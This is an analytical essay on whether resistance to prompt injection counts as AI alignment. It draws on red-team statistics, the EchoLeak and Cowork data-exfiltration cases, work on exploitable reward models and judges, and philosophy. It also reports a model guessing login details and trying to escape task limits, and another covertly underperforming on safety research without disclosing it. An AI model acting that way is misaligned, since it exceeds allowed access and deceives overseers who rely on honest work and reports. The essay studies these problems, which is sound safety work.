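On the saved attacks, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds with probability *p* = 0.004. The formula then gives a chance of 1 − 0.996^15, or about 5.8 per cent, that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Gray Swan measured 4.8 per cent. For Fable 5, the formula gives 8.6 per cent, and the measured rate was 6.5 per cent.

The measured figures are lower mainly because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If 90 out of 100 scenarios were impossible to break and 4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the other ten, the average success rate would be 0.4 per cent, the same as for Opus 5. Extra attempts would always fail in the 90 impossible scenarios, and many of the later successes in the other ten would be in scenarios the attacker had already broken. Within 15 attempts the attacker would break about 4.6 per cent of the scenarios, which is close to what Gray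 Swan found and less than the 5.8 per cent expected if all scenarios were equally hard.

The difference can become very large over 200 attempts. Gray Swan also makes Shade, a program that attacks a model and uses the responses to improve its attacks. The table shows the results of Shade's attacks on Claude models operating a graphical interface. The models could reason at length before acting and had no injection-specific safeguards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's card for that model, released in February 2026.

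| Model | Success per attempt | Formula's prediction for 200 attempts | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% (first attempt) | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 99% | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 30% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 13% | 14% (2 of 14) |

The Opus 5 results show most clearly why the formula overshoots. Shade succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario, and failed in all 200 attempts at each of the other thirteen. Its two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, so the formula's prediction happens to be close for that model, but two successes are too few to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic treats the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 here as noise.

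The improvement since February is too large to be noise. If Opus 4.6 faced fourteen scenarios, as the later models did, 78.6 per cent would mean that Shade succeeded in eleven of them. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test, since the September results were the first to include the switch to older models, but that switch affected only a tenth of Fable 5.1's requests in this setting. VentureBeat's summary of the February card, that persistent attackers breached the defences more than half the time, is out of date for this kind of task.

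For a certificate, the per-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, and the formula doesn't reliably correct it. For GPT-6 Sol, which failed 2.87 per cent of the time, the formula implies that an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The true number could be much higher if most of the failures come from a few weak spots, or as low as one if the attacker knows where they are. A tester has to make the repeated attempts and report in how many scenarios an attack succeeded.

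Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the attacker would get one victim on average. But the outcomes would not be independent, because many of those inboxes may use the same model, and an email that hijacks one assistant will probably hijack others like it. So most of these emails might hijack no assistants, and occasionally one might hijack many. An individual firm may find that risk acceptable, but an insurer or regulator responsible for all the firms would worry more about many of them being hijacked at once.

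### An attacker that adapts

Saved attacks are also a weak test because attackers wrote them for other models, whereas an adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular model and defence it faces. Gray Swan's own benchmark hints at how much this matters. Models that were targets in its contests do worse on the saved attacks than models that were not, because contestants tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that no contestant had targeted. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that the low figures come from attacks written for other models.

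In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are tailored to a particular model. It tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The strongest attack already in the set worked 11 per cent of the time. The institute then worked with British government testers to write new attacks for this model, and the best of these worked 81 per cent of the time. It also found that repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The model is old by now, but the first comparison is still useful because only the attacks changed.

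Defences also look worse when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic cites as a warning against fixed benchmarks, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

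Anthropic's September card contains a newer and even cleaner example. Gray Swan attacked the same models in the same 40 coding scenarios with two versions of Shade, the second of which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results without injection-specific safeguards, and with the models reasoning before they acted:

| Model | Success per attempt, older Shade | Success per attempt, stronger Shade | Scenarios broken, older Shade | Scenarios broken, stronger Shade |
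|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Anyone who certified Opus 5 using the older test would have reported that it resisted 97 per cent of attempts. Against the stronger attacker, the same model resisted 9 per cent.

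The row for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because the filters for cybersecurity content passed about 64 per cent of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. But the filters diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may well have included the most effective injections, so this result does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune. In a separate test on web browsing, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not involve an older model, so Fable 5.1 is not immune in general. Customers get a system that includes the filters and both models, and in coding the safeguard against misuse for hacking made that system more vulnerable to hijacking.

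Anthropic considers the stronger test a useful stress test but an unrealistic threat model. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's set-up, and each of hundreds of failed attempts gives the defender a chance to notice. This is a reasonable objection to treating 90 per cent as a forecast, but it is weaker for widely sold products. A fraudster can buy the same invoice assistant, connect it to a fake company and practise on it without the victim seeing anything. The fraudster can't copy the firm's own records and rules, though the protection these give will vary between firms.

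Safeguards outside the model help, but much more against single attempts than against repeated ones. Anthropic runs probes that check the results of each tool call for text that looks like an injected instruction. In the stronger coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 91 to 18 per cent for Opus 5 and from 57 to 13 per cent for Fable 5.1. Yet with the probes running, Shade still broke all 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 36 of 40 for Fable 5.1. The probes would delay a patient attacker, which helps mainly if somebody is watching for failed attempts.

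The web-browsing results look far better. In these tests, Anthropic combined the probes with a second filter that can block a dangerous action before the model carries it out. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, compared with 29 successes when both safeguards were off. Anthropic's testers had developed these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, so nobody had adapted them to this pair of safeguards. The zero is encouraging, but it is a result on a fixed test, like the 2.68 per cent for Opus 5 before it was tested against a stronger attacker.

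### Two attacks on real products

Success rates show little about what happens when an attack gets through, which is easier to see in products people were using. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers questions about a company's emails and files. Cross cites it as an attack that could steal data without the user doing anything. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. They sent an employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injections. When the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background and follow the instructions. It put confidential information into the address of an image, which the employee's browser fetched automatically, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft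 fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, had a similar problem in January 2026. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a document that a user might download and give to Cowork along with a folder of private files. The instructions told Cowork to upload a file to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. Cowork's internet restrictions allowed this because those servers were on the list of trusted addresses. VentureBeat reported that the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions, but Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected that it was not fair to ask this of people who don't program.

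Researchers carried out both attacks, and there is no sign that criminals had used them first. The model was only one of the things that failed. Copilot's data could not have leaked if the browser had not loaded the image, and Cowork's could not have leaked if the product had checked whose account was receiving the file. A lower attack success rate would have made these attacks less reliable, but blocking these routes would have stopped them even if the model always followed the attacker's instructions.

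### Whether resistance goes with good behaviour

If resistance to hijacking and good default behaviour reflected the same quality, models that score well on one should score well on the other, and a certifier could treat a poor prompt-injection score as a warning about alignment. Anthropic measures both for each new model, so its system cards allow a rough check.

The alignment scores in this comparison come from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. An investigator model puts the model under study through simulated situations, setting its instructions, playing its users and giving it tools. A judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit for the September card used about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and Claude Mythos 5 served as both an investigator and the judge. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores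 are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

The table below therefore gives relative positions for the audit. The injection figures are the share of attempts that succeeded, measured without injection-specific safeguards. Fable and Mythos share weights, and Anthropic ran the injection tests on Fable and most of the audit on Mythos.

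| Model | Misaligned behaviour in the audit | Coding, stronger Shade | Graphical interface | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Least of the four | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Slightly more than Opus 5 | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | More than Mythos 5.1 | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | More than Mythos 5.1 | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

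Whether models that resist injection also behave better depends on the injection test. With a graphical interface, the two models that did better in the audit also resisted best. In coding, Opus 5, which had the best audit result, resisted worst, while Sonnet 5 resisted best by a wide margin. Sonnet 5 also resisted best in web browsing, although Anthropic judged when it released the model that its alignment fell short of recent Opus and Mythos models.

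The newest models have twice set a record for resisting the saved attacks without setting one for alignment. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than another earlier model, Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 then beat that record, but Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the audit. Over longer periods, resistance and alignment have both tended to improve. Sonnet 5, for example, resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and does better on most measures of alignment. One would expect this if Anthropic were working on both at once, so it isn't good evidence that either one produces the other.

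Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's slightly worse audit result to the model being somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate when a user asked it to do harm. This helps explain how audit and injection scores can diverge, since injection tests measure whether a model follows instructions from a third party rather than from its user. A model could become more loyal to its user, and so harder to hijack, while also becoming more willing to do harm on that user's behalf. The audit would count this change against the model's alignment, even though the model might still be trying to do what the user wants, which is how Christiano defines alignment.

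The two scores also partly measure the same thing. The audit penalises a model for accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation, on which Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 and about the same as Mythos 5. It also penalises a model for helping when a message that appears to come from another AI asks it to undermine a safety measure. Both weaknesses are close to what a hijacker exploits. This overlap should push the two scores together, which makes it more notable that they diverged. A certifier who added an injection score to the audit score would also be counting some of the same gullibility twice.

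These results do not support a firm conclusion about models in general. Four models from one developer, trained in similar ways, are too few to estimate a correlation, and the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in the audit is small. The injection figures are also harder to interpret because older models answered some of the requests. Anthropic has kept changing its tests, and in September it disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results for Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when the models had been reasoning. The alignment audit includes little testing of very long tasks or of models working in groups. By the measure that cheema discusses, awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent of its audit transcripts and Opus 5 in 32 per cent.

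Evidence from other developers is thinner. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews OpenAI's card for two models released in November. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but OpenAI found that their resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development and responded by adjusting what they refuse. This is only indirect support, because a jailbreak is not a hijacking, but one kind of robustness again changed while most alignment scores stayed about the same.

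### Misbehaviour with no attacker

A model can resist hijacking and still behave badly when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic found an example in tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, where Fable 5.1 withstood all but two of Shade's 2,800 attempts to turn it against its user. Some training tasks had presented the model with a login screen and no password, and rewarded it for getting past the screen anyway. When Anthropic ran a test with new tasks of this kind, Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, tried to guess the login details every time without any encouragement, as did all the other Claude models in the test. In about a fifth of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried something more drastic to break out of the limits of the task. Anthropic removed the training tasks that it found to reward such behaviour from future runs.

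OpenAI reported a more worrying example in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when asked to help with some kinds of safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was to make AI safer. Its responses did not disclose that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

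The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A person might also have objected to some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model appeared to cooperate while doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this.

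This case involved no third party, injected text or false claim about who was speaking. The model knew what its principal wanted and delivered less, which is a failure of intent alignment on almost any reading of Christiano's definition. An injection test could not have detected this, however strong the attacker, because it measures whether a model already pursuing its principal's aims can be turned away from them.

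## Why might hijacking count against a claim of alignment?

The Claude models that best resisted hijacking were not consistently the best behaved, so a poor injection score is weak evidence of bad behaviour elsewhere. There are at least four other reasons to count hijacking against a claim of alignment, and they do not all apply to the same models.

### Habits in place of judgement

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that successful attacks expose a flaw in how developers align their models. In outline, the argument is:

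1. An aligned model reliably follows the norms its developer chose, even when those norms conflict.
2. Many successful attacks get a model to break one norm by appealing to another.
3. These attacks work because training gave the model habits of response, not the ability to weigh norms against each other.
4. So a model that falls for them is aligned only shallowly.

The norms are usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers teach them to models largely through preference fine-tuning, in which people or other models compare possible responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Millière considers this training shallow in two ways. First, it makes unwanted abilities harder to reach but doesn't remove them. Research that Millière cites found that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response to a sensitive request, and that a little further training,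 sometimes on harmless examples, can bring the harmful behaviour back.

Second, the habits extend only to requests that resemble the training examples. A model that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb will probably also refuse to explain how to build a missile. But an attacker can frame the request so that refusing seems unhelpful or unkind, and the model then follows whichever habit the wording triggers more strongly. Developers can train against each new trick only after somebody has found it.

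Millière contrasts this with how people handle conflicting duties. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The promise is a real reason to act, but preventing the accident is a stronger one, and a person can work this out by thinking. People often go with their first intuition instead, which makes social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) possible. A caller might pose to an employee as a colleague who has lost access to files just before a deadline. The employee has a duty to help colleagues and a duty to protect data, and may choose the wrong one under pressure. With time to think, the employee can ask what would happen if they refused, whether there is a safer way to help, and what company policy requires. Millière thinks this ability to reason about conflicting duties makes people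 much harder to trick than language models.

Millière tried several attacks on DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that the reasoning often did not help it resist them. R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the dangerous answer anyway. In another case it refused in its final answer, but had already written out the dangerous information while reasoning. OpenAI's o1 did better than the older GPT-4o on one jailbreak benchmark, though 28 per cent of attacks on o1 still succeeded. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, attacks on o1 succeeded slightly more often than attacks on GPT-4o. Millière sees more promise in "deliberative alignment", a method OpenAI used on o1, which trains a model to reason specifically about the developer's safety rules.

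Both models are now old, but newer results support the narrower claim that reasoning is not enough to prevent hijacking. Claude Opus 5 reasoned before it acted in the stronger coding test, and Shade still hijacked it in every scenario. That result does not show that the reasoning failed in the way Millière describes.

The most serious objection is that people can deliberate and still fall for con artists, so a lack of deliberation can't fully explain why models are hijacked. Millière replies that people mostly fall for these tricks when they are too rushed, tired or overloaded to deliberate, and that AI systems don't have these limits. Officials trained to handle highly sensitive information are remarkably hard to fool. Millière also sees no reason to settle for human performance, just as we would want self-driving cars to crash less often than human drivers. The reply is plausible, but it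 relies on research about human psychology and fraud, not on an experiment that tried the same attacks on people and models.

Millière answers two other objections more briefly. One is that developers could harden a model by altering its internal workings, without teaching it to deliberate. Millière responds that attackers have got around such methods, which also make models refuse many harmless requests. The other is that some attacks would still work on a model that deliberated well. Millière agrees, but thinks a separate filter can easily catch many of these, such as strings of meaningless characters.

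#### From jailbreaks to injection

Millière's paper is mostly about jailbreaks, which it calls prompt injection, and it mentions attacks planted in web pages only in passing. The difference between the two matters for the second premise. A jailbreaking user is a principal, so the model has a reason to help, which it must weigh against the possible harm. The assistant has no duty to help a stranger who hides a command in an invoice, so helpfulness and harmlessness both favour ignoring the command. If the assistant obeys, its mistake is giving the command any weight at all, rather than weighing two norms badly.

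The argument fits better when an injection appeals to the principal's own interests. The fake invoices that Sublime Security observed offered a discount that was about to expire. An assistant reading one would face a real conflict between saving the firm money and taking time to check the account, like the employee whose supposed colleague has a deadline. A habit of being helpful could lead it to skip the check.

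The third premise may apply even to bare commands. A model trained on examples of injections might learn to ignore text that looks like those examples, without learning to consider who wrote it. It would then resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones. Opus 5's results fit this pattern, since it resisted most attempts by the older version of Shade but few by the stronger one. But this is weak evidence, because a model with good judgement would also do worse against a better attacker.

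An earlier explanation carries over to injection more directly. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) traced the vulnerability to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given. If a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by another English sentence, the model will translate that one too, without any change to its weights. The firm relies on this flexibility when it sets up its invoice assistant with a paragraph of instructions, and the stranger exploits it by sending an email. Millière concluded that removing the vulnerability would be very hard without making models much less useful.

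If so, vulnerability to hijacking is part of being a useful language model, and it would be odd to count it against any one model's alignment. But the trade-off seems weaker than Millière suggested in 2023, because Gray Swan's saved attacks worked far more often on some developers' models than on others. Developers evidently have a lot of influence over how easily a stranger's text can redirect a model, so it is fair to compare models on this.

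### One success may be enough

Another argument concerns the harm that a single hijacking could do:

1. We want very capable AI systems to be aligned mainly because a misaligned one could cause a catastrophe.
2. An attacker who hijacked an aligned system of this kind could cause the same catastrophe.
3. The attacker would need to succeed only once.
4. So such a system should count as aligned only if it stays aligned on the worst inputs an attacker can find.

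*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "adversarial alignment" for this stricter standard. Some researchers believe that sufficiently advanced language models must be aligned to avoid an existential risk to humanity. The paper does not commit to this belief, but argues that if it is true, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating.

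Their experiments are now dated, since the models were small and an attack counted as successful if it made a model produce a chosen toxic phrase, such as a swear word. Carlini and colleagues tried two published methods of searching for harmful text inputs on Vicuna, an open chatbot that its developers had trained to avoid toxic output. Even the better method succeeded no more than 8 per cent of the time. That low rate could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak, and testers still have trouble telling which explanation is right when attacks fail.

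To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, for which they had already found a working input by brute force. A good attack should have found one too, but the better method did so in only 11 per cent of cases and the other in 3 per cent. When the methods had ten times as much text to work with, the rates rose only to 31 and 10 per cent, so the attacks were too weak to show whether Vicuna was robust.

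Image attacks were much stronger than text attacks, because software can adjust pixels gradually but can't do the same with words. The image attacks succeeded every time on all the image-reading models tested. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also make aligned models produce harmful output. Shade's results suggest they were broadly right, although Shade works differently from the search methods they had in mind.

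This argument sets a standard that is hard to meet. Even if a developer reports that every attack failed, that does not show how the system would behave on the worst possible input. One could therefore object that no useful system could meet the standard, and that most successful attacks do not matter enough to justify such a strict one.

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, propose a weaker standard in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They would consider robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They would tolerate an attacker who could always trick an AI into giving up 10 per cent more in a trade. They would even tolerate attackers who temporarily diverted most of an AI's resources, as long as this did no permanent damage and the attackers eventually ran out of ways to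 trick it.

By this standard, the invoice assistant's mistake is tolerable. Suppose attacks succeed once in a thousand attempts and each success costs the firm 5,000 dollars. A thousand attempts would cost the firm 5,000 dollars on average, which it can budget for or insure against. But an average is a poor guide when a single success would cause enormous, irreversible harm. Defenders of the argument can therefore give up the worst-case standard for ordinary errors and keep it for catastrophic ones. This version is much easier to defend, but it applies only to systems with the power to cause a catastrophe, which the invoice assistant lacks.

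Even then, the argument shows only that hijacking can be as harmful as misalignment, not that it is a form of misalignment. A misaligned system might look for opportunities to do harm wherever it is running, with no outside help, whereas a hijacked system does harm when an attacker who wants that harm reaches it. The hijacked system may behave normally again once the attacker's text is gone. Keeping outsiders away from a system protects against hijacking but not against the system's own aims. Someone who uses "aligned" in Christiano's sense could accept all three premises and still call the system aligned but dangerously insecure.

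### Models that train or check other models

Gleave and colleagues are less worried about outside attackers than about one AI system exploiting another. They distinguish between the main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which developers use to train or check it. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Developers rely on helpers to make a main system aligned, or to find out whether it is.
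2. Helpers have weaknesses that another system can exploit.
3. If training rewards the main system for a helper's approval, it also rewards exploiting those weaknesses.
4. So the main system may become misaligned while its helpers report that it is fine.

The most familiar helper is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score the main model's outputs. Developers then train the main model to get high scores. If the reward model gives a high score to some kind of nonsense, training will tend to find and reinforce it, even if neither model intends this. Reward models for language models have given high scores to gibberish. To limit the problem, developers usually penalise the main model for drifting too far from where it started.

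FAR.AI's experiments with the board game Go suggest that helpers may remain exploitable as they become more capable. Its researchers trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. KataGo can search through possible continuations before it moves, and is already strongly superhuman when it examines 2,048 positions. A later version of the attacking program still won 76 per cent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions. Go is only one domain, but the researchers chose it because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

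How much a vulnerable helper matters depends on what the developer uses it for. Gleave and colleagues estimated this for several methods, and described the estimates as subjective:

| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outputs during training, as a reward model does | Medium | High | High |
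| Helps people to supervise tasks that are too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Supplies behaviour for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers questions from copies of itself, whose combined work trains a stronger model | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An audit is safer than a reward model because the main system gets no direct reward for fooling it. But Gleave and colleagues point out that a laboratory is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and test again. Each repetition is another chance to produce a model that passes because of a flaw in the check, even if nobody intends this.

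An optimist could object that developers can do without perfect helpers if their method still works when some helpers fail. Gleave and colleagues themselves favour this approach, which they call fault-tolerant alignment. A developer could use several different kinds of helper, so that at least one is likely to flag a problem, and could stop the main system from querying them. The developer could also periodically return the main system to an earlier stage and retrain it with the latest helper. That helper would then only need to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick.

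These measures would reduce the risk, but by less if different helpers share weaknesses, and the Go experiments suggest that they often do. The program trained against KataGo also won about 3 per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never played, which is more than a human professional could manage. A human member of the team learned the trained program's strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could frequently beat one of those two programs.

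#### The same weakness in different roles

According to Gleave and colleagues, an aligned main system that attackers can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and repair the weakness. They are more concerned about helpers, because a weakness in a helper can make another system less aligned. Whether hijacking counts against a claim of alignment therefore depends partly on the model's role and on which system the claim is about.

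Claude Mythos 5 judged the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit. If something in a transcript could hijack the judge, the scores would be unreliable, and so would any claim of alignment based on them, even if Mythos 5 had no bad intentions. Its vulnerability would weaken the evidence that the models it judged are aligned. Whether Mythos 5 is itself aligned is a separate question.

The invoice assistant is a main system, so its vulnerability does not threaten any other model's alignment. But the reassurance from Gleave and colleagues only partly applies to it. The assistant can't retrain itself after an attack, and the firm can't restrict who contacts it, because its job is to read email from outsiders. Gleave and colleagues also acknowledge that good intentions are not enough if somebody can trick a system into acting against our interests. The limit on what the assistant may pay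 keeps the danger small.

A model can also take on a new role without being modified. If the firm has a second copy of its assistant approve the first copy's payments, the second copy becomes a helper. An email that fools the first copy will probably fool the second too, so the firm may overestimate how much protection it has added.

### Loyalty in circumstances that may never arise

The last argument draws on moral philosophy. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit argues that goods such as love, honesty and respect require more than good treatment in the circumstances that actually arise. Pettit wrote about people and did not apply the idea to AI. An extension to models might look like this:

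1. To call a model aligned is to credit it with something like loyalty to its principals, and not only with a good record.
2. Loyalty requires good treatment across a range of possible circumstances, including unlikely ones.
3. In some of those circumstances, a hijackable model would serve somebody else.
4. So a hijackable model lacks the loyalty that "aligned" implies, even if nobody ever attacks it.

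Only the second premise is close to anything Pettit defends. In *Restating the claims*, Pettit (2018) explains it with an example from Oscar Wilde. If you care for someone but would stop on learning that they had a name you dislike, you give them care but not love, even if the name never comes up. Honesty similarly requires that you would still tell the truth if it became inconvenient, and fidelity, the virtue closest to loyalty, has the same structure.

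Pettit also explains why unlikely circumstances should matter. With natural dangers, we mainly want to make harm less likely, which is why we get vaccinated. When the danger depends on somebody else's choice, we also want security, which means being protected whatever they choose. People therefore value legal protection even when everyone around them has good will.

The invoice assistant faces both kinds of danger. A supplier who mistypes an account number is like the virus, and the firm can reasonably ask how often this happens. A fraudster chooses whether to attack, so a low rate of past attacks gives no protection if the fraudster decides to attack tomorrow. If the firm's money is safe only because no capable attacker has tried to take it, the firm depends on strangers choosing not to attack. The comparison is imperfect, because Pettit is mainly concerned with changes in the will of the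 person we rely on, while in a hijacking the danger comes from the will of a third party.

A defender of the model could answer that Pettit does not require good treatment when stronger reasons override it, or when something excuses the failure by taking away the person's ability to act well. If someone drugs your friend and gets your secrets out of them, the friend has not been disloyal. Perhaps a hijacking is like the drug, and so is no evidence against the model's loyalty.

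This answer works for only some attacks. If every successful attack counted as a loss of ability, no attack could be evidence of disloyalty, and the second premise would have no content. We need an independent way to tell which failures are excusable, and Pettit relies on the criteria people already accept for excusing one another. By those criteria, a convincing lie about a bank account would probably be an excuse, but a plain order from a known outsider would not. A meaningless string of characters that makes a model obey seems closer to the drug, since it gives the model no reason to obey.

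Hurley's review of *The Robust Demands of the Good* raises a different difficulty. Suppose someone permanently conditioned a stranger to favour you in all circumstances, more reliably than your friends do. You might value this, but the stranger would not be your friend, so reliable good treatment is not enough for friendship. This seems to matter even more for AI models, because developers train their dispositions into them. Vulnerability to hijacking can still count against alignment, because that argument requires only that loyalty needs reliability, not that reliability is enough for loyalty. But resistance to hijacking does not prove loyalty, because a model can resist well and still guess at login details, as the model behind Fable 5.1 did.

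#### How wide the range should be

The argument's strength depends largely on which circumstances count. If only ordinary invoices count, an assistant that would obey anybody still qualifies as loyal, as long as nobody gives it a bad order. Counting every possible input would disqualify every person and model. Pettit asks for something in between, and notes that the added security need not be absolute.

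For the invoice assistant, a sensible range would include every situation, however unlikely, in which the assistant could tell that an instruction came from an outsider. It would leave out forgeries so good that a careful agent with the same information would also accept them. A threat model instead covers attacks that particular attackers are able to carry out, so it might well include an expert forgery. Under Pettit's approach, the range depends on whether the failure would be excusable, so obeying a crude command would count against the assistant even if no real fraudster would bother to send one.

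Nobody has settled what counts as an excuse for a model. We excuse a clerk who is tired or rushed at the end of the month, but an assistant doesn't get tired and can compare every new account number with the firm's records in seconds. A clerk, though, can recognise a supplier's voice on the telephone, which an assistant that only reads email cannot do. A fair standard would have to consider what the assistant could have checked, and the firm decides much of that by choosing which records and tools to give it.

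## Why might hijacking be a security flaw and not an alignment failure?

One reason to class hijacking as a security problem is that an attack's success often depends on things outside the model, such as what the firm lets it do and which facts it can check. On this view, the invoice assistant may be fully aligned with the firm's aims and still need protection.

### The compiler and the clerk

The NCSC's term for a hijackable model, the confused deputy, comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, and could name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also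 held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy finds no faulty code to blame. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the engineers widened the compiler's permissions. A check inside the compiler would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have good reason to write to it. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a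 file and grant permission to write to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

Nobody would conclude from this that the compiler was misaligned. The invoice case has the same structure, since the firm supplies the power to pay and the stranger supplies the account number. If the firm used capabilities to control payments, it would give the assistant a token for each supplier account an employee had checked, and the stranger would have no token to send.

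But one reason nobody blames the compiler is that it could not have noticed anything wrong. A language model can often recognise that an email is odd, so an employee is a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will succeed in deceiving the worker, so the employer also uses software that limits refunds and flags suspicious emails.

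OpenAI compares a hijacked model to a deceived worker because the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. It said the recipient's AI assistant was fully authorised to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. We would not normally call a worker disloyal for falling for such an email, and it seems fair to treat a model the same way.

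In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison because people can learn to spot scams, whereas the weakness in language models is built in, and OpenAI has to fix it. This is a fair point about responsibility, but developers are also responsible for ordinary security flaws, so that responsibility does not make hijacking an alignment failure.

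A better reply is that we do blame defrauded employees who were careless. A clerk who sends $5,000 to what is supposedly a supplier's new account, without phoning the supplier to check, hasn't stolen anything but has still let the firm down. Carelessness usually counts against a person's competence, but it begins to count against their commitment if they know the risk and could easily check but don't. An assistant that notes in its reasoning that the new bank details look suspicious, and then pays anyway, is in a similar position, unlike one that noticed nothing.

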